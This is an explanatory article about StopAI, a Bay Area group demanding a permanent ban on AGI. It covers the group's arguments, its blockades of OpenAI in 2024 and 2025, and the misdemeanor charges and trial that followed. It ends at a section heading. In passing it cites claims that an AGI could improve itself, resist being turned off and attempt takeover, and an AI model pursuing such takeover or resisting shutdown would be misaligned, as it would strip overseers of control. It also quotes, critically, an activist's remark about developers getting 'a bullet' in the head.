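# StopAI's blockades of OpenAI, and the arrests and trials that followed

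## Who StopAI are and why they want a permanent ban

StopAI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Its main target is OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and whose stated aim is to build AGI. Since 2024, StopAI members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices, gone to jail, and tried to get a jury to consider whether AI could kill everyone.

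AGI has no agreed test. OpenAI uses two definitions, both quoted in StopAI's press release of 24 July 2025: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and, more loosely, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In its own writing, StopAI uses a stricter definition, an AI more intelligent and more productive than any one person in every domain. The next stage is superintelligence. In its announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines this as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. StopAI expects AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly. An AGI could do AI research, so it could design a better version of itself, which could then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

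### The people

StopAI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag on social media, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after meeting through PauseAI, a protest network that asks for a temporary halt to the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, which both men wanted to do. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying "I kicked them out." StopAI's July 2025 release lists a third cofounder, Derek Allen, whom press accounts of the founding leave out.

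For a while most of the group lived together in a house in West Oakland, the public broadcaster KQED reported in December 2025. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved down from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami, and told reporters he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future. He was already an experienced protester. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in April 2022, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

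Wynd Kaufmyn is in her sixties and taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She met the two founders at a pro-Palestine protest and started going to meetings. Her politics predate her worry about AI. She told Morgan that the trouble comes from "corporations running the world", and she describes the cause as anti-establishment and anti-fascist.

The group is tiny. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that about 20 members came to the press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, and that no other news outlet answered the press release. By April 2026 five people shared the leadership. Sources disagree on whether Reichstadter, one of the two founders, was still affiliated by then. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and StopAI stated in April 2026 that it had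 removed both founders during 2025 (Kirchner's break came that November). Gazetteer SF, however, still described Reichstadter as affiliated when the trial began.

### What the ban would cover

Members usually summarize their demand as a permanent and binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence. The *Stop AI Proposal*, which the group wrote in August 2024 and last edited in February 2025, is the fullest version of the demand and goes well beyond this summary.

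StopAI wants governments to make companies stop all work on general-purpose AI models and destroy the existing ones, and to ban new ones permanently. "General-purpose" here means anything at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The ban would therefore take away chatbots that people already use, rather than start only when AGI is near.

The proposal would cap the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. Anything above 10^25 operations, about what GPT-4 took, would be shut down immediately. The group acknowledges that better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so it wants to lower the cap to 10^12. It would phase out systems above the lower cap gradually to protect infrastructure that depends on them, but it argues that a fast phase-out is better than a slow one because infrastructure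 collapse is better than extinction.

The lower number looks like a mistake. The group compares it with the 80 teraFLOPs it gives for IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but that figure is a speed, in operations per second, and a training cap is a total number of operations. A machine as fast as Watson performs 10^12 operations in about an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would ban nearly every neural network in use, including the small single-purpose tools the group wants to allow. The group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, only "whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive".

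The proposal also calls for breaking up companies devoted to general-purpose AI, tracking computer hardware the way governments track supplies for nuclear weapons, and letting professions vote to ban AI tools from their own work. It would ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. In the United States, a new federal agency would protect the public from AI. Its staff could not profit from the technology. They would also have to believe that controlling an AGI is impossible, so the agency would be unlikely to report that someone had found a way to do it.

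### The argument for "never"

Laid out in steps, the reasoning in StopAI's own documents goes like this:

1. Companies are trying to build a system smarter than any person, and such a system could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence.
2. No experiment can show that a system of that kind will stay safe forever.
3. If it ever came to want something that people cannot survive, they could not turn it off. Humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, and the same could happen to them.
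4. Extinction allows no second attempt, so the burden of proving safety falls on the builders.
5. They cannot meet it, so nobody should build the thing, whatever it might do for cancer or the climate.

The word "forever" in step 2 makes the ban permanent. Kirchner told KQED outside OpenAI in February 2025, "They don't have proof that it will stay safe forever." Someone who thinks safety research might succeed can ask for a pause until it does, but that pause would never end if no result could count as success.

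These steps establish, at most, that safety is unproven. In an October 2024 press release, the group claimed far more: that AGI had a greater than 99% probability of causing extinction because nobody could prove otherwise. This does not follow, just as being unable to prove that a house will never burn down does not make a fire 99% likely. Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, admitted that the release contained "a reasoning leap" and tried to supply the missing reasoning in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Ellen, 2024).

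Ellen's version starts from the same premise, that nobody can test an AGI that does not exist yet or model mathematically how self-modifying machinery will interact with the world around it. Complex systems fail in unexpected ways, and Ellen holds that control mechanisms have built-in limits and cannot catch every failure. He adds an argument from evolution. An AGI would consist of code and hardware that get copied with small variations, and the variants that best secure their own upkeep would spread. Making and maintaining silicon hardware takes extreme temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Given long enough, the machines would remake the environment to suit themselves, regardless of what the AGI "wanted".

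The obvious objection is that errors can be corrected. Things go wrong in semiconductor factories all the time, but people and automated systems notice the failures and fix them before they build up and kill everyone inside. Ellen answers that factories stay tolerable for humans because they need humans, and that machinery able to maintain itself would lose this restraint. This is a fair point about why AGI would differ from a factory, but it falls well short of justifying 99%, which requires that every attempt to steer the process fail, including attempts to make the harmless systems the ones that spread. An argument about what happens "over a long enough period" also doesn't support expecting extinction soon.

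### The authorities and the dates

In public, StopAI relies less on Ellen's reasoning than on alarming statements by famous people. Kaufmyn gave as one reason for her blockade a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". Altman said this in a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, in which he also said he thought the best case was extraordinarily good. The group's July 2025 release pairs the remark with one he made in 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Ellen calls the 2015 remark Altman's "signature joke", but the release presents it as a serious statement, with a footnote that leads to an unrelated survey of AI researchers.

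Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is a stronger witness because he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and has no company to promote. Members often cite him for a 20% chance that AI wipes people out. That is the top of a range he gave on BBC radio in December 2024, which PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* reports in full as 10 to 20 percent within three decades. In its own release, StopAI prefers higher numbers from interviews it dates to October 2024: a 50% chance that AI tries to take over within five to twenty years, and "kind of fifty fifty" on human survival. The takeover figure is not directly comparable with estimates of extinction, because an attempted takeover is a different event.

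The release also states that 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 19%. That figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), where it was the mean answer to one of several differently worded questions. Only some of the respondents saw that question, which asked about "severe disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction, and their median answer was 10%.

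The group's timelines are shorter than those of nearly all the authorities it cites. Before a court hearing in November 2025, Kaufmyn spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which means by late 2028. The proposal supports short timelines with forecasts from people building AI, including Elon Musk, who said in November 2023 that AI smarter than any human was less than three years away. Those forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, and extinction would be a further step. The July 2025 release also describes OpenAI's o3 model as "potentially AGI" based on a test called ARC-AGI. The test's creator, François Chollet, wrote in the post the release cites that he did not think o3 was AGI. Ellen said in 2024 that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him.

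StopAI has a decent reply to this. If AGI doesn't arrive in five years, the group will have been wrong but nothing terrible will have happened, whereas if people assume they have decades and are wrong, the result could be disastrous. That justifies acting early, but it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive that soon. Since late 2025, the group has toned down its warnings and talked more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. "We don't want the message to be all doom," Kaufmyn told Morgan.

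### Where the case is weakest

No technology, including dams and vaccines, can be proved safe forever, and a rule against everything that lacks such proof would forbid almost everything. StopAI argues in the July 2025 release that the builders of AGI must nevertheless demonstrate "absolute safety", because extinction is irrecoverable. That is a good reason to hold AGI to a much higher standard than a dam, but not to require certainty. A ban can't meet that requirement either, because nobody can prove that humanity without AGI will survive some future pandemic that AGI would have stopped. Since both choices carry risk, the decision has to depend on how large each risk is.

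Ellen partly accepts this. He would settle for a guarantee that the long-term risk stays under "some reasonably tiny % threshold", which someone might meet one day. His case for a permanent ban therefore depends on the much more contested claim that control is impossible.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Arc Magazine reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the odds of doom at 99.5% and above 95%, respectively. Hinton puts them at 10 to 20%. One of Ellen's colleagues argued that surveys understate the danger because researchers do not want to believe their profession could end the world. Ellen replied that surveys could just as well overstate it, since the field had promised for decades that powerful AI was imminent. A reader of his post warned that the 99% figure made the group sound like "an easily dismissible crank",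 and Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism of the release. The disagreement does little to help OpenAI's case, because even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry and is a strong reason to stop now.

It does not make a case for stopping permanently, and Hinton, whom StopAI quotes, disagrees with the group on this point. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), he backs a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". According to StopAI's second step, such a consensus could never be justified.

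A permanent ban would have to be enforced in every country, even as training gets cheaper each year. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the page of a campaign tied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says a ban in one country would be useless because development would continue in the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, therefore starts from an agreement between states. StopAI also wants an international ban, but it plans to win the United States first because the leading companies are there. It would then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully if those governments will not listen. It cites a poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on AI even at the risk of falling behind China, but the poll does not show what the Chinese government would do.

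Winning over the United States alone would be hard for 20 people. The proposal uses a figure from research on nonviolent movements, associated with the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, that campaigns to topple governments very often succeed once 3.5% of the population actively takes part. In the United States that would be around 12 million people. StopAI planned to find them by getting attention through peaceful law-breaking, and it thought a few activists could start by repeatedly barricading the doors of AI companies.

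## The first blockades, autumn 2024

StopAI carried out its barricading plan three times in under six weeks. On Thursday 12 September 2024 the group blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building at 1515 Third Street, in San Francisco's Mission Bay. On Tuesday 24 September it blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, and on Monday 21 October it blocked that entrance again. The dates and addresses come from StopAI's notice inviting supporters to the trial it expected in January 2025.

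### What happened on the three days

Few details of the three actions are on record. The notice names the two founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, as the defendants for all three. It includes no other names, no durations and nothing about what the police did. Most of the other details come from Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who defended the group's press release, but he wrote a week before the October action.

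Less is known about the road blockade of 12 September than about the other two. Others may have joined Kirchner and Reichstadter, and they may have blocked the road for five minutes or two hours. It is also unclear how much they disrupted OpenAI, because the company did not formally open its new headquarters in Mission Bay until March 2025.

On 15 October, in the comments under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Ellen wrote that "catch and release" was "what's happening right now". He meant that police were taking protesters away and letting them go without pursuing criminal charges to trial. He was presumably describing the September actions, since the October sit-in took place six days later, but he did not say whom the police had caught or on which day.

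StopAI's plan for 21 October was to sit down at the Florida Street gate at noon and wait for the police to arrest its members. Once released, they would go back and sit down again, repeating this until a judge ordered them held in jail to await trial. Ellen named Kirchner and Reichstadter as the two willing to be arrested repeatedly. According to the notice, they did block the entrance that day, but it lists no later blockade, so the plan seems to have stalled that autumn.

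Later accounts disagree on the dates. KALW (2025), a San Francisco public radio station, reported in November 2025 that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors "last year", which would put the chaining in 2024. KQED, whose reporter photographed the chained doors, dates that protest to 22 February 2025. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades ran "from October to February", which leaves out September. The notice is better evidence for the dates because StopAI wrote it within months of the events, for a court case that depended on them.

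### Why they chose obstruction

StopAI also protested lawfully. On 10 January 2025 it held a protest outside OpenAI's Third Street offices, with "LEGAL" in capitals in the invitation's title. Participants were to hold signs for two hours without blocking a road or a building entrance. Eighteen people signed up, while five signed up for the trial date that same week. But the founders also wanted to break the law, and Holly Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out of PauseAI for that reason.

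The press release gave the most ambitious reason for going further, claiming that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI companies' offices and data centers. Ellen toned this down in his commentary. He thought a few people could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labor and hardware that AI companies use. His version is much more believable, because two people at one gate cannot do much to a company with several offices, especially if they leave when the police move them.

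Getting attention was the more realistic aim. Kirchner appeared on the podcast *For Humanity* on 14 October 2024, a week before the second Florida Street blockade. "What I want to do is get on the news," he said, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an opinion piece hostile to the group.

Obstruction could also get the protesters a criminal trial before a jury, which picketing on a sidewalk could not. StopAI planned from the start to plead the necessity defense, the claim that an otherwise criminal act was needed to prevent a greater harm. In its press release, the group predicted that a win might let it block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content".

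A commenter who had been a law clerk at an appeals court explained that an acquittal in a trial court generally sets no binding precedent, so the next blockade could bring a new prosecution. Even if a higher court ruled that such blockades were not a crime, police could still clear the entrance, and OpenAI could sue the protesters for damages. Ellen admitted he had not considered a lawsuit. He noted that Kirchner had no money to pay damages, and wondered whether a civil case might be another chance to argue against OpenAI in public.

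Readers on the forum LessWrong pressed Ellen on whether disruptive protest works. One complained that his post focused on the 99% extinction figure without explaining why ordinary democratic channels were too slow or how blocking OpenAI's doors would help. Ellen agreed, but said he and Kirchner were too swamped by work and their living situations to write an explanation. He pointed instead to earlier movements, saying he would rather use tactics that had worked for civil rights, feminist and climate campaigners than rely on "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". One of his examples was the Children's March of 1963, in which thousands of Black schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, walked out of class to protest against segregation. StopAI had only two people ready to go to jail repeatedly, so the march is little guide to its chances.

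Another comment on the post gave a fuller theory, taken from Roger Hallam, a cofounder of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Hallam thinks it does not matter much if most people dislike a protest, because they may still end up approving of the cause, and the few who like the protest are the committed people a movement needs. In his theory, if the authorities ignore the protesters, the group keeps growing, and if they overreact, public sympathy makes it grow faster.

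San Francisco police removed the protesters, and the District Attorney's office charged them with misdemeanors, which are less serious than felonies in California. The protesters neither escaped consequences nor became martyrs, and StopAI did not grow much. Techdirt cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, roughly as many people as turned out for Wynd Kaufmyn's trial in 2026.

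Another reader worried about the timing. He expected ridicule because the public saw no immediate danger from AI, and suggested waiting until AI caused some concrete harm and barricading OpenAI then. Ellen replied that AI was already causing harm, and listed companies training models on personal and copyrighted data, creative workers losing jobs, and deepfakes. These are real complaints, but people who share them might want compensation or regulation rather than the permanent ban StopAI was asking for.

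### What they told the public

Ellen wanted the defendants to testify about present harms as well as extinction. The founders were blunter. Kirchner said on the podcast that he wanted an aggressive prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". Reichstadter promoted the October blockade with a post saying of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. StopAI's own argument, that OpenAI was recklessly gambling with other people's lives, is a serious accusation but doesn't require the company to want anyone dead.

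The belief that everyone might soon die also changed how the founders thought about punishment. "We don't really care about our criminal records," Kirchner said on the podcast, since a record would mean nothing if they were about to die. Techdirt connects a similar slogan with the blockade of 24 September. The reasoning is sound if the danger is as close as Kirchner thought. But ordinary penalties would not deter anyone who accepted it, and it does not by itself rule out actions more extreme than sitting in a doorway.

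Ellen wrote that StopAI was nonviolent and would refuse to work with any activist who had other plans. But in September 2024, the month of the first two blockades, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Techdirt quotes the post as a warning sign. Reichstadter was not announcing a plan, and the actions he is known for have all been nonviolent, but the post undercut Ellen's public assurances.

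The protesters planned to cooperate with the police. Ellen described officers moving them around as part of the process, and cited Kirchner as saying that the protesters would leave when the time came. This kept the sit-ins safe for everybody, but it also let the police decide how long each blockade lasted, which fits an action meant to be seen better than one meant to stop work at OpenAI.

### The road and the doorway

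StopAI blocked a public road in its first blockade and an office entrance in the next two, and California law treats these differently. Section 647c of the state's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to willfully and maliciously obstruct people's movement on a street, sidewalk or other public place. In the code, "maliciously" broadly covers an intent to annoy someone or to do a wrongful act. The offense does not require a complaint from a property owner.

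Section 602, the trespass law, protects those who own or occupy private premises. One common violation is refusing to leave a place closed to the general public after the occupier, or an officer acting at the occupier's request, has told the person to go. Whether a sit-in at an office door is trespass therefore depends partly on where the property line runs and whether anyone gave that order.

Ellen thought the Florida Street gate, at a building OpenAI shared with other tenants, opened straight onto the public sidewalk, which would mean the protesters were not on private property. He was unsure, and left it to Kirchner to correct him. If he was right, trespass would be hard to prove for the two Florida Street actions, but the sit-ins could still be illegal because the obstruction law covers sidewalks too. He expected that protesters at data centers would often be on private land, with security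 guards ready to act.

The choice of target also affects who is inconvenienced. Blocking an office door mostly affects the people StopAI is accusing, rather than drivers who have nothing to do with AI, as blocking a road does. All the blockades the notice lists from after 12 September were at a door.

### From arrest to a trial date

The court set one trial date for Kirchner and Reichstadter, covering all three actions, at 9 a.m. on 6 January 2025 at the 850 Bryant Street courthouse, eleven weeks after the October blockade. KQED describes the charges against StopAI's members as trespassing and other misdemeanors, but does not say which day each charge relates to. Ellen had correctly expected charges, saying it would "highly surprise" him if the authorities let the group keep barricading the doors without pressing any. The law clerk had thought there was a good chance that San Francisco would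 keep arresting and releasing the protesters, because that is usually less trouble than a trial.

No trial took place that January. Techdirt writes that the two men "went on trial" on 6 January, but it seems to have assumed that the trial went ahead as scheduled. StopAI's notice had said that the judge would most likely postpone it until late in the month. Gazetteer SF reports that the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco was Kaufmyn, in 2026.

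StopAI gave no reason for expecting the delay, but postponements are routine in cases like this one. A defendant who is out of jail can insist on a misdemeanor trial within 45 days of arraignment, the hearing where the court reads the charges, but many waive that right to give their lawyers time to prepare. A defense that raises the risk of human extinction would take more preparation than most. On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and the new arrests brought more charges and defendants.

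The trial date changed repeatedly. In September 2025, TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* reported that Reichstadter's case would go to trial that month. Techdirt gives 20 October as the first day of a jury trial, but KQED reported that the defendants were still waiting for one in December. A StopAI press notice said the trial of Kirchner, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter, who by then faced charges over repeated blockades, would start on 21 November. Kirchner did not appear in court that day, and a dispute over whether Sam Altman would have to testify was still unresolved. The next date, 5 December, was postponed to 29 January 2026.

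By December 2025 the three defendants openly admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and said they were going to court to publicize their cause. A San Francisco jury finally heard a StopAI case in June 2026, but only Kaufmyn was on trial, and the charges concerned the chained doors of February 2025. That blockade took place almost seven weeks after the first trial was due to begin.

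## 22 February 2025: the doors of OpenAI chained shut

StopAI called its next blockade "a legal protest" in its online invitation. It was set for Saturday 22 February 2025, from 2 to 4 p.m., at 1455 Third Street in Mission Bay, near the building where the group had blocked the road the previous September. But the group also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of OpenAI's doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

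The protest repeated the group's usual demand that the US government shut down OpenAI and every other company building AGI. It was also a response to the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee. In October 2024, the *New York Times* reported his claim that the company broke copyright law, and he died at home in San Francisco the next month. The invitation to the protest alleged that someone had killed him. It called for an FBI investigation and for federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The county's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and Balaji's parents are suing the city and county in connection with it, Fox LA reports.

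The event page lists 75 people as having gone, compared with 18 sign-ups for the legal protest in January, but the 75 may be registrations rather than people who turned up. Some of the increase may also have come from interest in Balaji's case, so the figures are weak evidence that support for a ban on AGI had quadrupled in six weeks.

### The chain and the sit-down

Sam Kirchner announced the blockade through a bullhorn. "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company," he said, according to a KQED reporter who was there. He argued that OpenAI should not exist if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone, and he invited the crowd to join "this act of civil disobedience". In an interview at a protest outside OpenAI that month, he said the company was "literally building Skynet in there", referring to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator*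 films.

Guido Reichstadter also gave a short speech. He said that OpenAI was "not a legitimate business" and that people had a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. The group wanted to put this argument to a jury. Then he ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He, Wynd Kaufmyn and others sat down in front.

*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), a San Francisco District Attorney press release summarizing the evidence at Kaufmyn's trial, is the main source for what the police did next. OpenAI called 911 to have the protesters removed. Officers arrived and told them they were on private property but could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. Officers cited them, and someone cut the chain off the door.

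### How the two accounts compare

KQED and the San Francisco District Attorney agree that there was a locked chain on the front door, that people sat in front of it, and that police stepped in. Their accounts differ mostly in what they leave out. KQED's account, in a December 2025 article about a later arrest, did not mention the 911 call or the offer of the sidewalk. The District Attorney did not mention that the offices were closed, and only KQED reported that police removed some of the protesters.

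The offer of the sidewalk therefore rests on the prosecution's account. This is still fairly good evidence, since it comes from a trial at which the defense could challenge the witnesses. But the release was also written to announce a victory, and its opening line is misleading about Kaufmyn's part. It says she was convicted of "placing a chain and locking" the headquarters, as well as of trespassing. KQED's reporter saw Reichstadter put the chain on, and further down the release attributes the chain only to "the protesters". Kaufmyn sat in front of the door and refused to move. The difference may not matter much legally, because in California a person who helps someone else commit a crime can be guilty of it too.

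KALW's account is probably wrong about the chain as well as the year. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that three members chained themselves to the doors, but an eyewitness and the trial evidence both indicate that the chain was on the doors and the protesters were in front of them.

Accounts of what the police did also vary in wording. KQED described police "detaining" several people, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, while the District Attorney said police issued citations. Fox LA, relaying the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported three arrests for trespassing. These accounts can all be true, because California police often arrest people for a misdemeanor and then release them with a citation, a written notice to appear in court.

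Police arrested three people, half the number StopAI had said would risk arrest. Some may have changed their minds, or officers may have decided not to arrest everyone who sat down. Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Kirchner were the three people later awaiting trial together, but Kirchner was not necessarily the third person arrested that day, because he already faced charges from 2024.

### Blockading a closed office

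Kirchner told the crowd that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system". Levy said the aim was to stop employees from going to work. But it was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so few if any employees were there.

Even a weekday blockade would have had a limited effect. AI companies train their models in data centers, which keep running when someone locks an office door, and many of their staff can work from home. At most, the chain could have kept out a guard, a cleaner or an engineer who was working over the weekend and needed the front door. There is no evidence that anybody tried to get in. The protest did interrupt whoever noticed it and called the police on OpenAI's behalf, but it came nowhere near stopping work on AGI.

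The timing made more sense if the aim was to get attention. People with jobs can come to a protest on a Saturday afternoon, and a chained door makes a good photograph even if the office is empty. KQED was still using its pictures of the blockade nine months later. Reichstadter told the broadcaster that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world", which is much more plausible than a claim that it had slowed the company down.

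The office being closed was also a legal problem for the prosecutors, because two of the four charges against Kaufmyn required them to prove interference with OpenAI's business.

### What prosecutors had to prove

All four charges were misdemeanors. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 602.1* gives the text of the law on interfering with a business. The clearest guide to the other charges is CALCRIM, the standard instructions that California judges read to jurors. The Judicial Council of California, the policymaking body of the state's courts, publishes them. The table summarizes what each offense requires.

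| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business, section 602.1(a) | The defendant intentionally interfered with a lawful business open to the public, by obstructing or intimidating its customers or people trying to carry it on, and refused to leave when the owner, the owner's agent or an officer acting at their request asked | 90 days in county jail, a $400 fine, or both |
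| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business, section 602(k) | The defendant willfully entered someone else's land or building, intended at that moment to damage property or interfere with a lawful business there, and actually did so | Six months in county jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
| Unlawful assembly, section 407 | The defendant willfully took part in an unlawful assembly and knew it was unlawful | Six months in county jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
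| Refusal to disperse, section 409 | The defendant was at the scene of a riot, rout or unlawful assembly, a public officer lawfully ordered the defendant to disperse, and the defendant willfully stayed | Six months in county jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |

**Interfering with a business.** The refusal to leave is the part that most clearly fits the facts. OpenAI asked for the protesters to be removed, officers passed on the request, and Kaufmyn stayed. Sitting in front of a chained door is also plainly obstruction, but it is less clear whom she obstructed, because the law refers to customers and to people "attempting to carry on business", and the office was closed.

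The law also covers only a business establishment "open to the public". That describes a shop or a bank better than a software company's headquarters, where visitors normally need an appointment. Prosecutors could answer that OpenAI sells its products to the public, but the wording seems to refer to the premises. Reichstadter's remark that OpenAI was not a legitimate business was a weaker objection, because the legal test is whether the business is lawful, and no court had ruled that developing AGI was illegal.

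Section 602.1 does not apply to people engaged in lawful union activity, or to people whose activities on the premises are protected by the state or federal constitution. Holding a sign and making a speech about extinction are generally protected, but locking someone else's door is not. Kaufmyn was protesting and obstructing at the same time, and the exception does not specify how to treat a person doing both.

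The First Amendment restrains the government and generally gives nobody a right to protest on a private owner's land, but California's constitution goes further. In a 1979 case about the Pruneyard shopping center, the state's supreme court held that people could collect signatures there against the owner's wishes, because a mall open to everyone works somewhat like a town square. Prosecutors have to show that a business is open to the public, but the more open it is, the stronger the protesters' claim to speak there. An office entrance on a Saturday is not much like a town square, which weakens that claim, but for the same reason the office is not obviously open to the public.

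The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of all four charges in June 2026, but her lawyer said the judge dismissed this charge over First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

**Trespass with intent to interfere** has no exception for speech, and nobody has to ask the trespasser to leave. It requires that the person intended to interfere when they entered, so someone who walked up to OpenAI's door to hand over a leaflet and only then decided to sit down would not be guilty. The protesters had brought a chain and a large padlock, and StopAI had announced the sit-down in advance, so the group's intent was easy to show. For Kaufmyn, prosecutors had to show that she personally meant to interfere when she stepped onto the property.

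The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2930. Trespass* (2025) also requires that the defendant actually interfered with the business or damaged property, not just intended to, and traces this requirement to court decisions of 1970 and 1972. The Saturday timing is therefore a real objection here too. Prosecutors had two reasonable answers. Running a building includes controlling who goes in and out, which OpenAI could not fully do while someone else's padlock was on the front door. The instruction also covers damage to a "property right", and being able to use your own door is arguably one. I expect most jurors would accept either answer, but neither means that StopAI had stopped OpenAI's work.

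Section 407 defines an unlawful assembly as two or more people gathering to commit a crime, or to do something lawful in a violent, "boisterous, or tumultuous manner". Section 408 makes taking part a misdemeanor, according to Justia's text of the code. For lawful acts, the state's supreme court ruled in 1973 that noise and disorder are not enough and that there must be violence or a clear and immediate danger of it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2685. Participating in an Unlawful Assembly* (2024).

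Nobody reported any violence on 22 February, so the unlawful assembly charge had to rest on people gathering to commit a crime, in this case trespass or obstruction. It therefore largely depended on the first two charges, since the assembly was legal if sitting at the door was legal.

Prosecutors also had to prove that Kaufmyn knew the assembly was unlawful. One possible reply was that the protesters sincerely believed the law was on their side, since Reichstadter had claimed a right of necessity. But Kirchner had made that reply harder a few minutes before Reichstadter's claim by calling the blockade civil disobedience, which normally means breaking the law on purpose. The announcement that people would risk arrest also made it difficult to argue that nobody suspected a crime.

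**Refusal to disperse.** This charge depended on the previous one, because prosecutors had to show that the protesters refused to leave an unlawful assembly. Section 409 also covers riots, but a riot requires force, violence or a credible threat of violence, and a sit-down in front of a locked door involves none of these. The District Attorney's release therefore gives the wrong impression when it describes the charge as a refusal to leave a "riot".

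Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2686. Refusal to Disperse* (2025), a person who stays after a lawful order to leave can be guilty even without having taken part in the assembly. A guest who came for the "legal protest", never touched the chain and stood near the door after such an order could therefore have committed a misdemeanor. StopAI put its less committed supporters at some risk by holding the rally and the blockade in the same place.

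### The penalties

Section 602.1 sets the maximum penalty for interfering with a business. Shouse Law, a California defense firm, gives the maximum for both unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse as six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Section 602 sets no special penalty for trespass under subdivision (k), so California's default misdemeanor maximum applies, which is also six months and $1,000.

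The maximum sentences for the four charges add up to about 21 months, but Gazetteer SF reported when the trial opened that Kaufmyn faced up to a year. The figure is probably lower because California courts generally cannot punish someone more than once for the same act, and all four charges concerned a single afternoon sit-down.

### A few feet of private property

Much of the case depended on whether the protesters were on OpenAI's property or on the sidewalk. Both business charges require the defendant to be on someone else's premises or land. If the protesters had moved the few feet to the sidewalk, as the officers suggested, they could have kept chanting and giving speeches within sight of the door, and neither charge would have applied. They could still have broken the separate law against obstructing a sidewalk if they had blocked people's way.

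In this respect, the February blockade gave prosecutors a better case than the 2024 sit-ins at Florida Street, where the gate may have opened straight onto the sidewalk. On Third Street, officers told the protesters that they were on private land and roughly where it ended, so the protesters could not easily say afterward that they had crossed the boundary by accident.

The offer also weakened any complaint that the police had silenced StopAI. Public sidewalks are among the places where American law protects protest most strongly, and the protesters could have made their case to passers-by just as well from there. But they were hoping to be arrested and tried because they wanted to tell a jury about human extinction. Moving would have ended the blockade and probably prevented the arrests and the trial.

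The offer may have helped prosecutors less on the charge of refusing to disperse. Under the standard instruction, an officer needs no particular words but must make clear to a reasonable person that the order is to leave the area. Telling people that they may carry on together a few feet away is not obviously an order to break up. Officers may have given a formal order after the protesters turned the offer down, but the District Attorney's summary says only that they "refused to move".

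### Admitting the blockade

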